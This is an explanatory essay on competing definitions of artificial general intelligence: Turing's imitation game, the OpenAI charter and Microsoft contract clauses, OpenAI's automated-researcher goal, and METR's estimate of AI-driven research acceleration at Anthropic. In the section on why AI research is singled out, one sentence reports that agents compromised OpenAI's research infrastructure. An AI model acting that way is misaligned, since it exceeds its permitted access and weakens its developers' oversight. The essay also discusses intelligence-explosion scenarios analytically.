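# How artificial general intelligence is defined: automating AI research, or understanding and relating to the world as people do

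## What artificial general intelligence has meant since the term was coined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can take on the range of mental work that people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Several companies are trying to build such a system, and forecasters try to predict when one will exist. Beyond this broad meaning, people who use the term disagree about which abilities the system needs and how good it must be at them, so the term can refer to very different systems.

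The differences became obvious in autumn 2026. In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). In October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still thought it was two to three years away (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*). In November Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks) might come as soon as 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute had polled a panel of experts and skilled forecasters in the spring, and their middle estimate for AGI was 2050.

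These people were considering much the same AI systems. Some of the spread must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. But some of it comes from people using one term to mean different things, and those differences in meaning have a history.

### From Turing's game to a book title

Alan Turing ran into the same trouble with the word "think" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered defining the word by its ordinary use but dismissed the idea as absurd, since an opinion poll would then decide whether machines can think. He replaced the question with a test called the imitation game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, sends both of them typed questions, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator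 would be wrong as often as when a man played it.

Typing hides everyone's body, which Turing considered an advantage because he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The game also doesn't test how a machine arrives at its answers. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong. He replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well, which leaves open that a capable machine might fail.

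The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Some press accounts, including Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, date the phrase to the mid-20th century. The ambition is that old, but Turing, who wrote about thinking machines in that era, did not use the phrase.

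Gubrud (1997) wrote about war in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, and worried that fully automated arms production would make the balance between great powers unstable. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He wrote that such a system need not resemble the brain or be conscious.

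Gubrud also thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, since a machine does not tire and copies of it would not need a twenty-year education. He discussed the idea that AI with human-level knowledge and reasoning could engineer its own improvements and set off an explosion of intelligence. The 1997 paper therefore contains both ideas that now divide forecasters, a general replacement for the human brain and an AI that improves AI. Gubrud treated self-improvement as a consequence of general ability, not as part of the definition.

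The phrase spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he "didn't love it tremendously", and that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had rejected "strong AI" partly because it seemed insulting to call a chess player as good as IBM's Deep Blue "weak AI", and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He saw flaws in the new name too, noting that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

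Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the term's appeal to the mood after Deep Blue, when some researchers felt that colleagues working on single tasks had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was in AI research at the time, heard the term as a put-down because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. Both accounts appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, and they are broadly compatible. The term began as a reaction against narrow AI. Its supporters had little need to define it exactly because they were trying to draw others to a neglected goal, and for years hardly anyone was close enough to that goal for the definition to matter.

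### What a definition has to settle

A forecaster needs a line between what counts as AGI and what doesn't. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked of the phrase "generally smarter than humans": "Which humans? Smarter at what? Across which environments? Under what conditions?" Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar point about "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify the humans, the tasks or the conditions. Anyone who defines AGI has to choose the tasks and the people for comparison, and decide whether inner workings matter, whether physical action counts, and whether the system must be able to learn new tasks.

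Whether a hypothetical system, Q, counts as an AGI depends on these choices. Q is software with no robot attached. Across 100 varied jobs that people do at a computer, it beats a typical adult at 95, a professional in the relevant field at 60, and the best person in the world at 5. One of those five is designing and running experiments in AI research. Q was trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand years. It retains nothing new after training, so a user who explains an unfamiliar filing system on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday.

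A system that can do most jobs, but not nearly all of them, as well as professionals do would look like an AGI when compared with the typical adult. Compared with professionals, it would qualify if the definition says "most jobs" but not if it says "nearly all". It would fall far short of the best people in the world. The term "human-level" doesn't specify which of these comparisons to use. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that it can't, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that there is no standard human to measure against.

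One can also drop the comparison altogether. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general even though they were barely articulate. Q counts as AGI on this view, as do much weaker systems. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived some years ago.

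The choice of tasks can be put in a formula. Majumdar measures the generality of a system $A$ as

$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $\Pi$ is the system's score on it, $B$ is the budget of computing power, time and tools, and $\mu$ is the mix of tasks, which sets how often each kind comes up. $G$ is the average score over that mix. Suppose Q scores 0.9 on every computer task and 0 on every task that needs hands. If physical tasks make up a tenth of the mix, Q averages 0.81. If they make up half, it averages 0.45. With a pass mark of 0.8, the same system passes under the first mix and fails under the second.

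This is why it matters whether a definition of artificial general intelligence includes physical action. Turing left it out, and common definitions later dropped it when robots proved clumsy, as Mitchell told Scientific American.

An average can also be high even if a system fails some tasks completely. Majumdar gives a stricter measure, the highest score that a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 5%, Q scores zero even when only a tenth of the tasks are physical, because it fails all of them. A definition based on "most tasks" uses something like the average. Hassabis's definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, is closer to the stricter measure, although it leaves out physical tasks.

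How a system works did not matter to Gubrud, or to Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, who graded AI systems by what they can do. It does matter to Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. By that standard, Q fails even at the jobs where it beats everyone. Judging by performance is much easier, since anyone can check a score. But a person who passes the bar exam can probably do many related things, while a machine with the same score may be repeating its training data, so its score is weaker evidence about tasks outside the exam.

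Q also fails if the definition requires learning, because it does not retain what it is told. An employer would not keep a clerk who forgot every instruction by the next day, however capable the clerk was otherwise.

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against different definitions of AGI. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns skills. Under economic definitions it stayed open because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. One person did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts carry little weight now and are less interesting than how they differed by definition.

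Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about AI will not end the dispute over what "AGI" should mean, because the rival definitions rest on different values. That may well be right, but the dispute is less of an obstacle to forecasting, since two people who disagree about the definition can still agree on whether Q beat the professionals at 60 jobs.

### Two definitions that pull apart

Two of the many possible definitions matter most for forecasts. Under the AI-research definition, AI becomes AGI when it does AI research better than human researchers. Under the human-like definition, AGI must match the range of human understanding and, in some versions, the range of human action in the world.

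A typical person cannot do AI research, so the AI-research definition is not simply the lower bar, even though it names only one occupation. A machine with a typical person's full understanding and a human-like body would satisfy many versions of the human-like definition but could not do AI research. Conversely, Q is the best AI researcher in the world but cannot boil an egg. Many excellent human researchers cannot cook either, and nobody doubts their general intelligence, but they could learn in an afternoon. Q's inability to learn is a better reason to say that it lacks something people have than its current inability to boil an egg.

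The narrow definition, automating AI research, attracts forecasters because an AI that can do AI research might soon build whatever it still lacks, such as the ability to cook. Someone who expects this will give nearly the same date for both definitions. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August 2026 leading AI developers were already saying that machines had begun to accelerate their own development.

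Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded AMI Labs, gives reasons to keep the dates apart. He argued in Seoul in October that language models do well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, whereas most of what happens in the real world is far harder to predict, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes, roughly the amount of data a four-year-old has received through the optic nerve in some 16,000 waking hours, at about two megabytes a second. LeCun concludes, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

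The calculation shows that text is a small sample of experience. AI systems may still be able to learn the rest, since the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from them, and developers can also train on video. But someone who accepts LeCun's view could, without contradiction, expect AGI soon under the AI-research definition and much later under the human-like one.

### What a forecast consists of

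A careful forecast spreads probability over dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, is in 2030. Readers often confuse the two. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later had to add a note to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

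A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the written test that decides whether the event has occurred. Turing supplied one in 1950 when he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly.

The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its past predictions each year, and fairly strictly. Of the previous ten, it marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the AGI prediction comes with no definition, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it.

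The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI before asking its panel when it would arrive. The definition was an AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs, and the panel's median answer was 2050. That is 23 years later than the date in "AGI 2027", but nobody can say how much of the gap is a disagreement about AI, because the 2027 date has no stated event attached.

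Changes in forecasts are easier to interpret when they come from one person. Hassabis said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three years away, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻. If he meant the same thing by AGI each time, his beliefs about AI changed.

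Two people's forecasts are easier to compare when both are about the same event. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November 2026 podcast debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date of 2040 was for a different event, full automation. When both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil around 20%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

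## OpenAI: from economically valuable work to an automated researcher

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This was only a statement of aspiration at first, but a year later the company put nearly the same words into a contract with Microsoft, and a good deal of money came to depend on them. By late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had more or less given up on defining AGI and was instead giving a date for an automated AI researcher.

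### Most of which work?

The word "most" in the charter applies to work, not people. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* paraphrases the definition as outperforming "most humans", which would be a much lower standard. Most humans can't do surgery, so a machine could beat most of them at it and still be useless to a hospital. The natural comparison is with people who do the job for a living, though OpenAI didn't specify this.

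It also didn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs or most pay. In an economy of 100 workers, for example, 40 might work at computers and earn $100,000 a year each, while 60 work with their hands and earn $40,000 each. An AI that outperformed all the computer workers but none of the others would cover 40% of the jobs and 62.5% of the wages ($4 million of $6.4 million). It would therefore count as AGI only if work were measured by pay.

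The charter doesn't exclude physical work. Bricklaying and nursing count as economically valuable work, but a system could meet the definition without doing either if the remaining work makes up a large enough share of the total.

The total also changes as machines improve. Two centuries ago most people farmed, and machines now do most of that work, but no one considers farm machinery generally intelligent. To be usable, the definition would have to fix a date for the list of jobs. Reuters adds that laws or ethical worries could prevent a capable system from being used, in which case employment figures would understate what it can do.

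Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, had proposed a similar standard in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He called it the "employment test" and offered it as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Doing a job acceptably is a lower bar than OpenAI's "outperform", and probably a more sensible one, since employers hire many people who are competent but not exceptional. Using a fraction also avoids having to define "most".

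Nilsson argued for general systems that people could teach to do a new job, as they would teach an apprentice. He did not want the field to raise its score by building thousands of special-purpose machines. OpenAI's charter sets no such condition. It defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, so a large enough collection of specialist systems would seem to meet the definition.

OpenAI has not always used the charter's wording. Where the charter has "highly autonomous systems", Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* has "automated systems", which says less about how far a system must work without supervision. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", the phrase that Rebecca Johnson criticized. That phrase leaves out work, the one part of the charter's definition that an economist could try to measure.

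### The contract with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The public first saw the text of that agreement in May 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the 36-page contract contains the charter's definition almost word for word. The only difference is that the contract uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", so a group of specialist programs might not qualify. Probably nobody chose the singular for that reason, but lawyers could still dispute what it means.

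Some Microsoft executives disliked the clause from the start. According to Futurism, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, they thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft signed because it was so far behind in AI.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a test that looked more concrete. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report in The Information that revealed this test in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the test was added to the requirement that AGI outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

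People sometimes misquote the figure as $100 billion of revenue, which is a much easier target than $100 billion of profit. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the $100 billion was roughly the sum of those capped returns. A company with annual sales of $100 billion and a 10% profit margin would need ten years to pay investors that sum, even if all its profit went to them. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. Under a separate arrangement in the partnership, OpenAI pays Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue.

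The test was also about the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system qualified before it had earned the money, and Microsoft could have disputed the sales forecast. Deciding whether a system met the threshold therefore still required judgment. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors than as a description of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return on its early investments, which is not far from the threshold.

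Futurism also relays a report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent (a model that writes and tests software over many steps) that outperformed an advanced human programmer. It's hard to see how programming, a single occupation, could amount to most economically valuable work, but people inside the company were apparently willing to treat this one important skill as enough.

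Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Those rights would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from a delay, which is a good reason to use an independent panel. But in its announcement Microsoft did not name the panel's members or specify the standard they would apply.

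Reuters compares the arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pass the cost of hurricanes and floods on to investors. After some bitter disputes, the people who write them moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. AGI has no such trigger, and a panel of experts with an unpublished standard is a poor substitute.

The panel's role did not last long. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. But on 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Quartz (2026) both interpret the announcement as the end of the AGI clause, and Quartz adds that Microsoft no longer has to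 assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before determining its obligations. The jury saw the 2019 definition a few days later, when it was already of only historical interest.

AGI may still be a condition in another contract, OpenAI's investment agreement with Amazon. According to Reuters, The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. The filings that GeekWire examined mention a milestone that would require Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. The definition of the milestone is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it is AGI.

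### An intern and a researcher

On the same day as the panel agreement, Altman was asked on a livestream when AGI would happen. He replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process over a number of years. OpenAI's goal was "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and he preferred to define that "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI planned to build an automated research intern by September 2026 as a first step. Altman called that date "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and conceded that the company might fail completely.

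Altman kept using the term "AGI". According to Reuters, he said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", and OpenAI talked of an "AGI era" when it introduced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. But the term was becoming less important in the company's planning. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles that Altman published in April 2026 as less concerned with a future AGI than the company's charter was.

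Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes the intern from the researcher by how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk, he did not expect any system in 2026 to handle an instruction like "Go improve model capability". Researchers would have to give it a specific technical idea to try or a specific change to make to how they run an evaluation.

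OpenAI defines the intern fairly clearly, as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In an earlier, more demanding account, the intern was to tackle tasks of that length independently. That account comes from Velikov's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which summarises a journalist's March 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, so the difference may be only a matter of paraphrase.

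The definition of the researcher has changed more, and some of the changes are in OpenAI's own words. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described the goal as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. In Velikov's summary, it had become a system of many agents for problems too large or complex for people. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expected less, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff.

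A company could give a third of its research work to AI in that way without having a system that could run a project alone. The goal is set for March 2028, but anyone who estimates the probability of meeting it still has to specify which of these events they mean.

### The report of September 2026

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it now had the intern. Fortune (2026) was also careful to attribute the metrics to OpenAI, and Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set and defined the goal, then measured and graded its own progress. That is a fair complaint, so the details of the evidence matter more than the announcement.

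In mid-August, according to the most quoted figure, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person worked. The investor Tunguz gives the figure as 3.14, which he changed to make a joke about pi. He also argues that the ratio is less like a tripling of productivity than like paying for a second and third shift. His caution is justified, because the ratio measures how long agents run and not what they achieve. An agent that spends a night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a serious bug.

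Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. This is some evidence that the agents help, since people don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time, but the researchers don't pay for the computing themselves.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly, which alone would let people run more experiments. The report does not show how much of the increase came from the added computing power.

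OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction of agent output tokens" (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This is only limited evidence that agents do little planning, because a single sentence can commit a team to six months of work, so planning would take up few tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

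OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition of the intern mentions longer tasks, of a few days, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

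The most persuasive evidence may be a smaller finding that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic. One team stopped holding its help sessions for lack of demand. Nobody set up the channel or the sessions to measure AI, so the numbers are harder to inflate by accident.

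OpenAI probably did meet its definition, largely because it is undemanding. A human intern who needed a correction on half of the day-long jobs they finished would still be an intern. But the same system would fall well short of the "highly autonomous" systems in the charter. None of these figures is an independent measurement of how much faster research now goes, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind them.

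### Why AI research in particular

AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. A system that replaced all of them would barely increase the fraction of jobs machines can do (Nilsson's measure) or the amount of economically valuable work they can do (the charter's). The reason for choosing this occupation must therefore be what happens after it is automated.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave that reason in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good's definition is very broad, but his argument depends only on the ability to design machines. A machine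 that did this better than people could start the same process even if it wrote poetry badly. OpenAI's goal includes only this ability from Good's definition.

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Suppose the first improved system takes a year to design, and each new system can do design work twice as fast as the last. The next ones take six months, three months and so on, so any number of them would take less than two years in total. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, every system takes a year and progress is steady. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether the designers improve faster than the problems get harder, which Good's argument doesn't establish.

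OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck in the loop. It expects computing power to be another limit. Safety problems can also slow research. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

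In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a related argument about science as a whole. He asked when AI would be able to do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He called such AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He argued that for a long time more people produced more ideas, which led to more resources, which supported more people. This loop weakened when greater wealth stopped leading to more children. AI scientists could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more computers and run more copies of the AI.

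PASTA is a much broader goal than an automated AI researcher, since it has to cover chemistry and medicine as well as AI. Karnofsky nevertheless introduced it partly to avoid arguments about AGI. He thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

Altman and Pachocki rely on a similar idea when they predict that, within the next few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. Their own additional reason is that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is a hard research problem, and they doubt that people can solve it fast enough without AI's help.

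One objection is that skill at a single task, however useful, is not general intelligence, just as Deep Blue's skill at chess was not. TechRadar's writer found the prospect of an automated researcher worrying, but still thought it would not be "full AGI as such". Pachocki might agree. According to Velikov's summary, he doubts that AI will match people in every respect by 2028, but thinks it could be transformative anyway.

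His reply is a good reason to watch for this ability, but a weaker reason to call it AGI. Governments monitor uranium enrichment closely because it can lead to nuclear weapons, but enriched uranium is not itself a bomb. If AGI is defined by a system's expected consequences, then whether a system qualifies is as uncertain as those consequences. If the feedback loop stalled, the world would have an excellent AI researcher but little else that people had expected from AGI.

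How narrow the skill is depends on how much of the job one includes. Running a specified experiment is narrow. But a system given only the instruction "Go solve alignment" would have to choose problems, notice when a promising result is wrong, and persuade colleagues to use scarce computing power on the next attempt. Those abilities are useful in many other jobs, so the objection is weaker when the goal is an automated researcher rather than an automated intern.

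## Anthropic: how far AI is speeding up AI research

The figures OpenAI published in September 2026 mostly measure how much its agents work and don't show how much faster its research goes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an outside group look into that question. The group was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

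METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably causing most of the speed-up. This is the best public evidence of how close AI has come to meeting the AI-research definition. But a company can double its speed using AI that is still worse at research than its own staff.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and use of AI. It did not try the unreleased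 models itself, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of what might slow the company down. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

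The explanation is plausible, because competitors would want to know what makes research go faster. But everyone else still has to rely on METR's judgment. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had discussed a role with one member of the team and offered them a job. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. None of this is a strong reason to think the conclusions are wrong, but outsiders can properly examine only the part that rests on benchmarks.

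### Measuring the pace of progress

A single benchmark measures progress poorly over several years, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, some easy and some hard, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so that AI models tested years apart can be compared. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and an updated version scored 134.3 that October. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released.

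The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a score of 134 doesn't mean 3% more ability than a score of 130. Growth rates are more meaningful because they don't depend on where the zero is. If scores had been climbing by 10 points a year and then climbed by 19, progress on the index would have become 1.9 times as fast.

That factor, 1.9, is METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The real uncertainty is wider, because the interval covers only errors in the models' scores. A point near the top of the index may also represent more or less progress than a point lower down. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

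Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out one lucky jump as the explanation for the rise in its average rate. The public models alone could fit that explanation, with a single leap at Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, and the old pace otherwise. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR was more cautious and thought the internal models made a lasting change more plausible. It also warned that Anthropic's fairly slow stretch before late 2025 would make later progress look faster by comparison.

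METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In that case, their scores are a worse guide to ability and 1.9 may be nearer the truth. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it's unclear whether the speed-up is modest or nearly a doubling.

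Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up factor of about 2 for tasks that someone can specify well, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They based this judgment on the redacted evidence as well as the index, which may be why it is firmer than the index alone would justify. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had modelled the question closely, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

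### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI progress can accelerate without help from AI. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of it in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which use a method invented by people to work through a problem at length before answering. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, likewise credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

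METR's account is compatible with that. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. The people METR interviewed disagreed. One researcher, whom Brinsa cites, recalled that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, whereas staff now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

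What "80% of a doubling" means depends on how one divides it up. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the added 1, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. But causes of growth usually multiply each other, and then the calculation is

$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.74,\qquad 2^{0.2}\approx 1.15,\qquad 1.74\times 1.15\approx 2.$$

AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast, and everything else multiplies that by 1.15. The same calculation gives an AI factor of 1.23 if the total speed-up is 1.3, and 2.41 if it is 3. The uncertainty about the total therefore affects the AI factor more than the choice between adding and multiplying does.

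### Why researchers must speed up more than research

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 means that a company would do equally well if it gave up all AI assistance and its technical staff instead worked four times as fast, whether they were coding, thinking or in meetings.

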